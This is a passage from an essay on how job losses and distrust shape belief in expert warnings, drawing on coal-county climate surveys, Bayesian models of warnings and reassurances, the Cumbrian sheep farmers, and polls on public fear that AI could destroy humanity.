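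The manufacturing row deserves as much attention as the coal row because it is one of the few direct measurements of whether people become less willing to believe a scientific warning when their area loses industrial jobs. It shows no sign that they do, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 6. However, the shocks it covers were fairly modest. A county qualified if 300 people worked in one branch of manufacturing, and the comparison counties averaged about 67,000 residents, so many of these places had plenty of other employers.

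### The motive to doubt

Campa and Szucs attribute the coal result to people's desire to think well of themselves. That is hard to do while earning a living from something that harms others, and doubting the harm makes it easier. When the mine closes, people no longer have this reason to doubt it.

They set this out as a small mathematical model. Suppose that a miner, weighing the evidence honestly, would put the chance that humans are changing the climate at *p*. The miner can talk themselves down to a lower figure, *π*, but self-deception takes effort, and the effort grows with the square of the distance:

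cost = ½ (*p* − *π*)²

Let *D* be the satisfaction that a miner's job loses if climate change is real. Lowering belief in climate change spares the miner some of that loss at a constant rate of *D*, but each further step down takes more effort. The miner stops when *p* − *π* = *D*, where *p* is the honest estimate and *π* is the miner's belief. If the honest estimate is 70% and *D* is 0.2, the miner ends up at 50%. If the mine then closes, *D* no longer applies and belief returns to 70%.

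The miner's job keeps belief at 50%, below the honest estimate of 70%, which already takes the scientists' warning into account. Trust in scientists plays no part in this gap, so a new employer would change the miner's belief far more than a more trusted messenger would.

The model also implies that the best-paid miners deceive themselves least, because better pay makes up for some of the guilt and so *D* shrinks as wages rise. Campa and Szucs do not test this, but someone with data on individual miners' wages and beliefs could.

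### How far to trust the coal result

The sample is small, with 1,547 people in total, or about nine per county in 2012 and eleven in 2022. The estimate stayed between 9 and 13 points in all five versions of the main analysis, but it was not statistically significant in two and only weakly significant in a third. The main version is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 20 points.

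The true figure is probably towards the lower end of the range. In 2012, people in coal counties were about 6 points less likely to believe in climate change than people in similar counties elsewhere. If coal jobs were all that held belief down, losing them should have closed that gap. A rise of 10 points would have put belief in coal counties well above the level in similar counties. When coal counties are compared with manufacturing counties, the estimated rise is 7 to 11 points, which is still more than the gap.

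Nobody asked the survey question between 2012 and 2022, so the data can't show whether belief rose soon after the layoffs, as the self-image account predicts, or years later for another reason. Belief had followed similar trends in the two groups of counties before 2012, which makes it less likely that they were already diverging.

The survey also interviewed different people each time, so sceptical miners might have moved away between interviews, but that could not easily produce a change this big. In a county split evenly between believers and sceptics, 17 of every 100 residents would have to leave, all of them sceptics, for belief to reach 60%. Campa and Szucs had no direct data on migration, but they found no detectable difference in population change between the two groups of counties, and a loss that large would have shown up.

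A harder problem for the self-image account is the small number of miners. The cut-off of 300 jobs is about 1.2% of an average coal county's population. Even if every miner had gone from sceptic to believer, belief across the county would have risen by only a percentage point or two, so most of the change must have happened among people who never worked in a mine. Campa and Szucs answer that many more people have relatives in the mines or sell things to miners, and that coal companies pay local taxes, sponsor events and cultivate an image as the backbone of the community. All of that is plausible, but it stretches a model of one worker's conscience to cover a whole county.

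Other explanations fit the same numbers. Both answers that counted as belief also called for action, so a miner who accepted the science but opposed new rules on coal had no answer that fitted. Once the mine had closed, that person could choose "some action should be taken" without a mining job to protect. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from people who changed their minds about policy, or who no longer had a reason to hide what they already thought. The businesspeople in Libby who were afraid to speak up had a similar reason to hide their views. These explanations still involve livelihoods, but they do not require anyone to have deceived themselves about the science.

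Another possible explanation is that people in the counties with layoffs began to hear different things about climate change. Campa and Szucs tested this for newspapers by estimating how many of each paper's readers lived in those counties, which would give the paper a reason to change its coverage. After accounting for this, the effect was slightly larger, at 11 to 15 points. They did not test whether people heard different things from employers, whose influence would have shrunk with the workforce.

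Evidence from oil and gas suggests that doubts about climate change can outlast the jobs. Campa and Szucs cite Dewitte's finding that American communities with a long history of oil and gas extraction form lasting attachments to the industry, with lasting effects on their views on the climate. By that standard, a coal county that lost its doubts within ten years would be unusual.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Campa and Szucs wrote that motivated reasoning "explains" Americans' persistent ignorance about climate change. In the July version, they changed "explains" to "contributes to". The weaker wording suits the evidence better. The finding is promising but needs a larger sample. It at least shows that losing an industry did not stop these communities from accepting a warning.

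### Belief went one way and votes the other

Even if belief in climate change rose in coal counties as the mines closed, these counties moved away from the Democrats, the party that promised to act on it. Coal counties were 2.5 points more Democratic than the country as a whole in the 2000 presidential election and 10.3 points more Republican in 2020.

In *Sources of Partisan Change*, Gazmararian (2023) traced part of this swing to natural gas. From about 2008, hydraulic fracturing, a way of releasing gas from shale rock, made gas cheaper than coal, and power companies switched to gas. Coal industry employment fell by 38% between 2008 and 2020. He compared counties where coal had provided more than 1% of jobs with similar counties nearby, in every presidential election from 1972 to 2020. After 2008, the Republican share of the vote rose by 4.9 points more in the coal counties than in the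 others. The gap was already wide in 2012, so it did not begin with Donald Trump's candidacy.

Like Campa and Szucs, Gazmararian found that coal was a special case. Republicans made no such gains in counties that mined iron, silver or sandstone, or in those that had large layoffs outside coal. This seems to conflict with research on the China shock, which found that lost factory jobs moved places towards the Republicans. But the tests differ, because Gazmararian looked for a jump in layoffs in an election year, whereas imports from China hurt factory towns over a decade.

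His explanation is that people wrongly blamed environmental rules for the fall in coal production. An economic study he cites attributes 92% of the fall to cheap gas and little of it to the rules. But people in a mining town can't see a power station hundreds of miles away switch from coal to gas, while the effects of rules are easy to see. One person he interviewed pointed to the large scrubbers that a coal plant beside a busy road had to install because of a 1990 law.

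Several pieces of evidence support this account:

- The swing to the Republicans was larger in counties further from new gas-fired power stations, where people had less chance to see what was replacing coal.
- In 60 interviews with miners, residents and politicians in south-west Pennsylvania, people worried about Democrats' environmental rules and did not blame gas.
- Local newspapers in the same area blamed rules for mine closures more than anything else, and so did cable news, especially Fox News.
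- The miners' union had endorsed a Democrat in every presidential election since 1972 but endorsed nobody in 2012, because members objected to environmental rules. Its representative knew that cheap gas was the main cause and said that "a lot of our members don't realize that".

The blame spread far beyond the miners because so many people knew a miner. Gazmararian also surveyed 606 people at county fairs in the region. When he asked how many of their ten closest friends and relatives worked in fossil fuels, the most common answer was all ten. He thinks this is an exaggeration, but it suggests how strongly people identified with the industry.

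These voters had mostly never heard what economists said, rather than heard it and ignored it. Their employers, newspapers and favourite television channels told them that regulation was killing coal, and fewer of them than before belonged to a union that might have told them otherwise. They were also partly right, since Democrats did want tighter rules on coal. A Franklin & Marshall College Poll essay on Pennsylvania, *fracking and the rightward shift of working class voters*, argues that the move from coal to gas probably helped create the stories about policy that broke old party loyalties.

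Campa and Szucs detected no shift towards the Republicans in these counties, but they estimated a rise of 6 points in the share of people who call themselves Republican, with a margin of error far too wide to rule out the 4.9-point shift that Gazmararian found in votes. The two studies also used different comparisons. Gazmararian compared coal counties with their neighbours, while Campa and Szucs compared coal counties that had heavy layoffs with coal counties that had lighter ones.

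If both are right, the shift toward Republicans lowered belief while something else raised it by more. Campa and Szucs put the gap in belief between Republicans and everyone else at 40 points or more in 2022, up from less than 30 in 2012. If 5 in every 100 residents had become Republicans and adopted their new party's typical view, that alone would have lowered belief by 2 points, but belief rose.

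No study has followed individual miners through both changes, so it is unclear whether the same people came to accept climate change and voted against the party that wanted to limit it. A former miner can consistently think the climate is changing and resent the party whose climate policies he blames for his town's losses. West Virginia's election results may therefore be a poor measure of belief in climate science.

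### Help for workers in exchange for climate policy

If people resent the cost of the remedy, paying some of it for them might change their answer. Policymakers call this transition assistance, and it covers things like pensions, lost wages, retraining and investment in places that lose an industry.

For *Fossil Fuel Communities Support Climate Policy Coupled with Just Transition Assistance*, Gazmararian (2023) surveyed people who rarely appear in national surveys, interviewing 248 people at county fairs in a part of Appalachia that produces coal and gas in the summer of 2021. He asked how likely they were to support a move away from fossil fuels to fight global warming if it came with help for fossil fuel workers and communities. At the fairs, 66% said they were likely to. A majority of fairgoers who shared a household with a fossil fuel worker also said so. In an online sample of 1,001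 Americans in early 2023, 83% said they were likely to support it.

The 66% support at the fairs is striking in a region that had swung so hard against Democrats, but it doesn't measure the effect of the offer of help, because everyone there heard about the help and some might have backed the policy without it. They were also answering a university researcher face to face and could imagine whatever kind of help they liked. In the national sample, Gazmararian varied the offer at random and found that it raised support, by about 11 points among Republicans.

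He then had people choose between pairs of detailed packages, with the features varied at random, to see which ones won support.

| Feature | People at the fairs | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for workers' health care or pensions | More support, by about 10 points | More support |
| Income during retraining | More support | More support |
| Vouchers for moving away | No more support | More support |
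| Length of retraining | Clear preference for about a year | Leaned towards shorter courses |

Coal-country residents and the wider public both supported protecting workers' income and benefits, which runs against the common picture of coal country as hostile to government help. The wider public also favored helping people move away, but coal-country residents did not.

The fair survey also included a rare test of how a dislocated community responds to unwelcome news. Of the people surveyed, 53% thought coal was still competitive. Gazmararian told a randomly chosen group that, because of cheap gas and renewables, "a move away from coal may be inevitable". This made them about 11 points more likely to choose packages that included training for clean energy jobs. People from fossil fuel households responded much as others did, and people without degrees responded more than graduates. He detected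 no effect among Republicans.

A single sentence from an academic about the end of their industry seems to have changed what some people wanted, in a place where one might have expected them to dismiss it. The evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from 248 people and the result is significant only by a one-sided test, a lenient test that assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The study also measured which policy people chose, not whether they believed the statement.

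Voting data, as opposed to surveys, give mixed evidence on transition assistance. The Obama administration's POWER Initiative gave grants to coal communities, but it began years after the decline, and Congress never fully enacted it. Gazmararian found that counties swung to the Republicans whether or not they received the money. There is some sign that recipients swung further, though probably because the grants went to the places in most trouble. Spain's government, by contrast, negotiated an agreement with coal regions before the closures, and Gazmararian cites research by Bolet and colleagues in which voters there backed parties that favoured phasing out coal.

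### Whether people believe the promise

A promise of help is a kind of reassurance, and a community that has lost an industry has usually heard several. Gazmararian and Tingley (2022), in *Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up*, argue that transition assistance often fails because the people it is meant for doubt that it will arrive, or that it will last. They see four reasons for a community to fear that a government will go back on its word:

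1. Another party may win power and cancel the programme. American unions accepted freer trade under President Kennedy in return for Trade Adjustment Assistance, and President Reagan later cut it.
2. A community that gives up its industry also gives up its bargaining power. Once the miners have scattered to other jobs, they can no longer punish a government that breaks the deal.
3. Taxpayers elsewhere bear the cost and may tire of it.
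4. People in declining regions may already distrust the government, because earlier politicians promised jobs that never came.

They may also doubt that the new jobs will be good, and with some reason. A federal tax credit for wind power has expired three times since the 1990s, causing a slump each time. By one estimate, local people got only 14% of the construction jobs on wind farms in North Dakota. The developer of a solar project in one coal community said all but a dozen of the jobs would last 12 to 18 months.

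Gazmararian and Tingley surveyed Americans nationally and in several regions tied to fossil fuels. People in south-west Pennsylvania and along the Gulf Coast, whom governments most want to persuade, were more pessimistic than the national average about whether green industries would hire. They were also more likely to think the jobs would go to outsiders. Party and location both predicted these doubts, so hard experience alone doesn't explain them.

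They also tested, in three experiments, whether a government could make its promise more believable.

In one experiment, people chose between investment plans for a county in decline. They preferred plans that nobody could reverse to plans that lawmakers could cancel by a vote, and plans that a president or governor could cancel alone were the least popular. Weak support from one of the parties reduced a plan's popularity more than any other feature, apparently because people took it to mean that the plan would not survive an election. The size and length of the tax credits mattered less. A guaranteed payment to local schools, which the researchers had expected people to see as a sign of good faith, made no difference overall, though Republicans and independents were slightly more likely to choose plans that included it.

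Another experiment offered retraining for renewable energy jobs, paid for by a loan. People were more willing to enrol when the state had made a commitment that gave it something to lose if the jobs did not appear. In the third, credible compensation made people more willing to accept environmental rules that would eliminate jobs in their community.

These experiments show that the design of a promise affects whether people accept it, but they used a national sample. Gazmararian and Tingley asked respondents to imagine living in a county that was losing its industry, and most had probably never seen such a promise broken. A former miner might be harder to win over or care even more about guarantees.

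At the county fairs, they told some people that politicians were promising new well-paid jobs in renewable energy, such as wind and solar, and told others that power companies were. They then asked how long the jobs would last. It made no difference who had made the promise. Democrats were slightly more hopeful than Republicans, but many people in both parties thought the jobs would not last.

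## Why distrust weakens some warnings and strengthens others

At the Appalachian county fairs, many people doubted that promised jobs would last, yet a single sentence about coal's decline changed what some of them wanted from the government. The Covid evidence is also mixed. People who distrusted scientists were more likely to refuse the vaccine, but people in the European regions where the financial crisis had increased distrust the most stayed home more during the first lockdown. These results seem to conflict much less if distrustful people doubt that an expert's statements depend on the facts than if they simply ignore experts.

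### How far a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, gives the amount by which a statement should change a listener's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance of danger is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the listener multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of what the expert says:

odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of this statement if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not)

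Suppose Anna and Ben live near a factory and both think there is a 10% chance that its fumes are harmful. A health official then warns them about the fumes. Anna trusts officials and thinks they warn people about 80% of real dangers and 10% of false ones, so she considers a warning eight times as likely when the danger is real (a likelihood ratio of 8). The warning raises her odds from 1:9 to 8:9, or a 47% chance that the fumes are harmful.

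Ben also thinks officials warn people about 80% of real dangers, but about 60% of false ones too, because frightened people vote them bigger budgets. His likelihood ratio is only 1.33, so his estimate rises to 13%.

The same calculation can be done by counting factories. Out of 1,000 factories like this one, 100 are dangerous. Anna expects 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, which would make 80 of the 170 warnings she hears true. Ben expects the same 80 correct warnings but 540 false alarms.

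Anna and Ben disagree only about false alarms. Officials who tell Ben how many real dangers they have caught won't persuade him, because he already believes they catch real dangers. He would need to see them look into a scare, find nothing and say so.

Ben could also change his mind if enough people warned him. About seven warnings would move him roughly as far as one moves Anna, but only if he thought the speakers had reached their views independently. If he thought the same source paid all seven, their warnings together would move him only as far as a single warning.

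### When the official says it is safe

Now suppose the official tells the neighbours that the fumes are harmless. Anna thinks officials say this in 20% of real dangers and 90% of false alarms, so her estimate falls from 10% to 2%. Another neighbour, Carol, thinks officials play down trouble and say this in 85% of real dangers and 95% of false alarms, so her estimate falls only from 10% to 9%.

| Listener and message | Chance of the message if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
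|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, warning | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Ben, warning | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Anna, reassurance | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| Carol, reassurance | 85% | 95% | 9% |

Ben and Carol both end up close to the 10% they started with. But Ben is much less worried than Anna after the warning, and Carol is about four times as worried as Anna after the reassurance. A pollster who visited the street after a warning would conclude that distrust makes people complacent, while one who visited after a reassurance would conclude that it makes them anxious.

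Carol is more afraid than Anna, but the reassurance has not made her more afraid than she was before. It would do that only if she thought officials were more likely to reassure the public about a dangerous factory than a harmless one. If she thought they did so for 60% of dangerous factories and 20% of harmless ones, for example, hearing the reassurance would raise her estimate of the chance that the factory is dangerous to 25%.

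Ben suspects officials of crying wolf and Carol suspects them of covering up. One person can't hold both views of the same officials, because officials who warn people about 80% of real dangers can't also say "safe" in 85% of them. Ben and Carol also react differently when the message changes. A reassurance would halve Ben's estimate, to about 5%. A warning would raise Carol's from 10% to 25%, because she expects officials to warn about 15% of real dangers and only 5% of false ones. The same warning would raise Anna's estimate to 47%, but it still moves Carol far more than a reassurance does. Most surveys measure how much people trust officials, not what they suspect them of, so Ben and Carol may well give the same answer.

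### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Carol is even more suspicious of the factory's owner. She thinks there is a 15% chance the owner would say the fumes are harmful if they are, and about a 1% chance if they are harmless. If the owner says they are harmful, her likelihood ratio is 15 and her estimate rises to 63%, well above the 47% that Anna reached after a warning from an official she trusts. If the owner says they are harmless, her estimate hardly changes.

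The owner's admission can be persuasive even if the owner is dishonest, as long as a false admission would be too expensive to make without a reason. Its effect depends on what the listener thinks the owner's interest is. If Carol decided that the owner wanted a government grant to rebuild the factory, and would claim harm in 10% of harmless cases, the admission would bring her estimate of the probability of harm only to 14%. Warnings from companies that build AI raise the same difficulty, because some listeners will hear an admission against the company's interest and others an advertisement for a powerful product.

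Some governments gave something like a warning against their own interest in March 2021, when they suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after urging people to get vaccinated. If the distrustful Europeans who then became more hesitant were like Carol, they had never been much reassured, so they were already closer to refusing. By the same arithmetic, people like Anna should have taken the suspension seriously, but the most trusting people barely changed their minds. They may have been waiting for the European regulator's verdict, which came within days.

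People don't consciously make these calculations, and the model leaves out some important influences on belief. A miner who doubts climate science because he earns his living from coal is not judging how often scientists raise false alarms. A voter who follows a party leader may not be judging scientists at all.

### Trust and fear in studies of risk

*Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, a review of studies on trust, reports that people with more trust in governments and health agencies were more likely to wear masks, get vaccinated and look for information during outbreaks. It also reports that people with more trust saw less danger in technologies such as nuclear energy and AI. Both findings make sense if officials mostly warn people about diseases and mostly reassure them about technologies. *The social amplification of risk framework*, an overview of research on how societies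 magnify or play down risks, likewise concludes that distrust in experts can raise or lower people's sense of danger.

Genetically modified food is a clear example of experts reassuring the public. Most people know little about it, so they have to rely on the companies that make it and the bodies that test it. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a Chinese study, cites earlier research in which people who trusted these organizations saw more benefits and fewer risks in the food. In 2014, Pew found that 88% of scientists connected to a large American scientific association thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the American public.

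Nuclear waste has met much fiercer resistance. Slovic, Flynn and Layman's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* describes how public fear drove political opposition that held up the US Department of Energy's programme for disposing of high-level waste. It traces the fear to images of dread that date from the discovery of radioactivity and became real with nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, many people started with a high estimate of the danger, which makes distrust matter more. If Anna and Carol both began at 50% instead of 10%, an official's reassurance would bring Anna down to 18% and Carol only to 47%, so the gap between them would be 29 points instead of 7.

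In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) sees conflicts over risk as a side effect of a very participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He also argued that bad news reduces trust much more than good news restores it. One reason may be that bad news is more informative. Suppose that careful nuclear operators hide a leak in 1% of years and careless ones in 20%. A hidden leak multiplies the odds that an operator is careless by 20. Each year without one lowers those odds by only about a fifth, so it would take about fourteen such years to bring them back to where they were.

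*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested Slovic's principle in two surveys, about the nuclear power industry and the food supply. People's reactions depended on both the kind of news and how much they already trusted the industry. Somebody who trusts an operator may blame a leak on bad luck, while a sceptic may take it as proof that the operator can't be trusted. A town that has lost faith in its institutions may therefore judge the next piece of bad news more harshly than a town that has not.

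These studies don't settle whether trust changes people's fears. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people surveyed. Most of the studies were surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect. People's fears could also change whom they trust. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect people's views of risk, noted in 2012 that Americans on the left had historically been the most distrustful of scientists on environmental risks, above all nuclear waste. It suggested that people who say they distrust scientists are often just expressing their view of the risk in question. For example, someone who hates nuclear power might tell a pollster that nuclear scientists are untrustworthy.

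### How the sheep farmers judged the scientists

Wynne's interviews with the Cumbrian sheep farmers can't prove cause and effect either, but they show in unusual detail how people come to think about officials as Carol does. After the Chernobyl fallout, the scientists insisted that the caesium on the fells had not come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex formerly called Windscale. Their evidence was the ratio of two isotopes. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination contains relatively little of it. Material from Sellafield had about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while fresh fallout from Chernobyl had only about twice as much.

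The farmers could not check isotopes, but they could see that the farms still under restrictions formed a crescent close to Sellafield. They also knew that the same scientists had already been wrong, with equal confidence, about whether there would be any effects and how long the ban would last. When farmers asked for measurements of the high fells from before Chernobyl, the ministry sent them a document that contained only later figures, and then figures for the lowland coast. The farmers concluded that the ministry either was hiding the measurements or had never taken them.

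Some farmers thought the scientists had known all along and lied. Others thought they were arrogant and did not know what they were talking about. Wynne points out that these theories contradict each other, and he explains the contradiction by saying that the farmers were defending their identity as skilled specialists. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubted that the story needed so much theory, and there may be a simpler explanation. A liar and a bluffer will both say that the caesium came from Chernobyl whether or not it did, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a farmer can ignore it without deciding which kind of scientist he is dealing with.

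The farmers' suspicion of Sellafield also went against their own interests. A single accident abroad hurt the price of lamb, but years of contamination from the plant next door would have hurt it more, so motivated reasoning of the kind found in coal counties should have led them to blame Chernobyl. Many had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, so they kept their doubts to themselves and would not share them with journalists. Wynne thinks an ordinary opinion survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

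The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire at Windscale. The farmers were right to doubt the claim, but those who blamed Sellafield for everything were wrong. Their distrust kept them from accepting a bad reassurance, but it didn't help them work out where the caesium came from.

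An admission of ignorance might have regained their trust. "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" a farmers' union representative told Wynne. Such an admission is a little like the factory owner's, because an expert loses some authority by making it, which gives a listener reason to think it sincere.

### Exclusion from science as a reason for distrust

The farmers had dealt with the scientists face to face, but most people never meet a scientist. The sociologist Gauchat developed what researchers call the alienation account of distrust. It holds that complex societies hand more and more decisions to specialists, and that people shut out of the specialists' institutions feel they have lost control and come to distrust those institutions.

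*Preregistration* (2026), a plan on the researcher Jan Pfänder's website for a study of about 22,000 Americans, turns the idea into questions a survey can ask. It distinguishes four ways of being cut off from climate science:

- **institutional**, such as feeling that a career in climate research was always out of reach;
- **social**, such as moving in different circles from scientists;
- **spatial**, such as living far from any college or research centre;
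- **informational**, such as rarely hearing about climate change in the news or in conversation.

The plan also includes a useful prediction that people who are cut off may accept that scientists are competent but doubt that they are honest, well-meaning or open to other views. *A science confidence gap* reports a similar pattern in a 2014 American survey of 2,006 people. Some had great trust in scientific methods and principles but distrusted scientific institutions, and the gap between the two was wider among the less educated.

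A plant closure could cut a town off in all four ways if the engineers leave, the technical college closes and residents no longer have relatives who work in laboratories, but this is a guess. Gauchat tested only a broad implication of the account, that trust in science should have fallen over time as specialists gained power, and found no evidence for it. Main data collection for Pfänder's study had not begun in May 2026, and the study will measure distance from colleges, not lost industry. Mills and St. Clair argue in Issues in Science and Technology that people grew warier of powerful institutions, which they see as unresponsive or even hostile, after large economic and cultural changes. Their account fits the history, but it does not separate the economic changes from the cultural ones.

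### Whether low status justifies distrust

In *Status Distrust of Scientific Experts*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that stubborn distrust, which survives evidence, proof of competence and displays of goodwill, can be rational even when it looks paranoid. His example is a mother in a poor rural area who refuses a cervical cancer vaccine for her daughter because she fears a plot to reduce the population. Showing her a study on fertility does not help if she thinks the researchers are part of the plot.

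Desmond starts from the idea that trusting someone exposes a person to that person's later decisions. Scientists have high status, which he understands as influence over what a society decides, and societies grant it on the understanding that scientists will serve the community. If a low-status person has reason to think that the scientists' idea of service leaves out her deepest interests, she can expect their decisions to conflict with those interests at some point. She can also expect other people to side with the scientists when that happens, because people tend to trust those of higher status. So she has a reason to distrust scientists because of their status, whatever any one of them tells her.

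His main case is the Havasupai, a Native American people who gave blood samples to Arizona State University for diabetes research. Researchers there reused the samples to study schizophrenia without asking again, and passed them to others who studied ancient migrations. The Havasupai sued the university. Desmond says that the researchers may have meant well but gave little weight to things the tribe held dear, such as its heritage, and that the courts treated the dispute as one about property.

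In Desmond's account, differences in status are not enough to justify distrust. A person must also have reason to doubt that the experts serve people like her, and a closed factory or a broken promise could give her that reason. Desmond claims only to have shown one way stubborn distrust could be rational, not that it is the best explanation of actual distrust. He leaves open how often doubts about whom the experts serve are correct.

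I suspect the argument fits refusals to hand over a decision better than refusals to accept a fact. The Havasupai were deciding whether to give strangers control of their blood, so it mattered a great deal whose interests the strangers had in mind. Those interests matter less to whether a measurement of caesium is right. Desmond himself notes that a cynic who thinks scientists care only about their careers can still believe many of their claims, because true results advance careers and other researchers can expose false ones.

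The reply in the same journal, *When is it Rational to Distrust Scientists?* (2026), rejects Desmond's defence of stubborn distrust as irrational but accepts that people can be right to reject scientists' advice. Its example is Love Canal, a working-class community in New York State on top of a chemical waste dump. Scientists repeatedly assured the residents that their homes were safe. The residents didn't believe them and brought in scientists of their own, as Fjelland recounts in *When Laypeople are Right and Experts are Wrong* (2016).

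The residents of Love Canal doubted particular people about a particular claim, and looked for evidence that could have proved their doubts wrong. The mother in Desmond's example thinks scientists are equally likely to make any statement whether it is true or false, and she treats evidence about the scientists the same way, so no experience could change her mind. Starting with a likelihood ratio of 1 may be reasonable, but never revising it is hard to defend.

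### How people without training can judge experts

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that people with a high-school education and web access can work out whom to believe, even if they can't follow the science. Wynne listed the questions that the sheep farmers were in effect asking, and they overlap less than one might expect with Anderson's criteria for judging experts.

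| | Anderson's tests | The farmers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Degrees, publications, standing in the field | Whether predictions come true, and whether scientists use local knowledge |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past misconduct, misleading statements | Whom the scientists work for, and their past secrecy |
| Response to criticism | Peer review, answering objections | Admitting mistakes, listening to farmers |
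| Agreement | Surveys of experts and of published research, consensus reports | Not on the list |

Anderson advises people to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts agree, and then to accept the consensus even if a few of them have made mistakes or been dishonest. That consensus must include researchers from diverse fields who check one another's biases, so scientists' near-unanimous view that the caesium came from Chernobyl may not have qualified. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government so, but that the physical scientists who dominated the official advice ignored them. Farmers could hardly have discovered this in 1986, so Anderson's advice might still have misled them.

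Anderson applies her tests to climate change and finds the answer within a few clicks of a web search. She concedes that many Americans don't use the tests, and blames misleading media, social circles divided by party, and people's habit of distrusting experts whose findings offend their values. The philosopher Levy is more forgiving, and argues that people come to bad beliefs by responding rationally to the evidence they have. Both explanations could apply to a coal town where the newspapers, the employer and most of the neighbours blame regulation for the closures.

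### How much one wrong forecast should count

The strongest objection to this sympathetic view of distrust is that economists' misjudgment of trade with China is not enough reason to distrust virologists or AI researchers. They have different training, methods and employers from those economists, and had nothing to do with that forecast.

The model supports this reply. A furniture worker might see a 20% chance that experts of every kind neglect places like hers. Their reassurances are as uninformative as Carol thinks if they do, and otherwise as informative as Anna thinks. When a scientist tells the worker that a new chemical is safe, her estimate of the danger falls from 10% to 3.9%.

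She thinks economists had a 70% chance of getting trade wrong if experts in general neglect places like hers, and a 50% chance if they don't, since even careful economists could have missed how fast Chinese exports would grow. When the factories close, her estimate of the chance of general neglect rises from 20% to 26%. This only slightly weakens the effect of the same assurance about the chemical, which now lowers her estimate to 4.3% instead of 3.9%. Her trust in economists should fall much further, because they made the mistake.

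Her doubts could reasonably spread further if unrelated institutions kept failing her. Five failures as telling as the one over trade would raise the chance of general neglect to 57%, and the assurance would bring her only to 6.4%. Libby, with its asbestos, is closer to that situation than a town that has lost only its mills. Doubts should also spread further when the same people speak again on the same subject. The Cumbrian farmers were judging the ministry's scientists on radiation a few weeks after those scientists had been wrong about it.

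People do not seem to reject science wholesale. Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier (2025), in *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States*, asked 782 Americans about basic science and found nearly universal acceptance, although substantial minorities of the public report little trust in science. This doesn't show that people will accept a new and contested warning about something they never learned in school.

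The content of the failed forecast matters too. The economists of 2000 offered reassurance, so the lesson for a furniture worker is that experts can be too quick to say that things will turn out well for places like hers. This distrust, which is like Carol's rather than Ben's, gives the worker little reason to dismiss a warning. She has more reason to doubt an economist who says AI will create as many jobs as it destroys than a computer scientist who says it could be dangerous.

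## Who believes the warnings about AI

If factory closures mainly make people doubt experts' good news, people in former industrial towns should doubt reassurances about AI but be no less likely than people elsewhere to believe warnings. Pollsters have measured alarm about AI many times since 2023, and some have published results by income, schooling and occupation, but they have hardly ever recorded whether a respondent's town lost its industry. Any answer about dislocated communities therefore has to rely mostly on poll responses from poorer and less educated people, wherever they live.

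### What the warnings are and who gives them

Experts warn that future AI systems could escape human control and wipe out humanity, and that AI will take over a large share of paid work. Some experts give both warnings.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the warning more bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

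Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". It also reports that Amodei published a long essay that month calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk endorsed it.

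### How many people believe AI could destroy humanity

Between just under half and three-quarters of people have told pollsters that they take this danger seriously. The answer depends a good deal on the question:

- In December 2025, YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,287 British adults whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. It found that 75% were, including 29% who were very concerned, and 20% were not.
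- Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, while 38% had little or no concern and 18% were not sure.
- In September 2026 the news organization Politico polled more than 2,000 American adults. According to Landymore, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

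The survey questions differed, so these figures don't show that Britons are more frightened than Americans, or that Americans' fear jumped over the summer. A "threat to humanity" could mean mass unemployment or a war fought with AI weapons, whereas "the end of the human race" has only one meaning. A scale that includes "moderate" also gives people who have never thought about the matter an easy answer. And a person can see a moderate chance of disaster without feeling concerned about it, as many smokers do.

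An earlier American poll gave a result closer to Politico's. YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, and most thought AI would one day destroy humanity, as Android Central reported in *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*.

Most Americans also accept a premise of the warning. In YouGov's spring survey, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so, and 27% thought that was unlikely.

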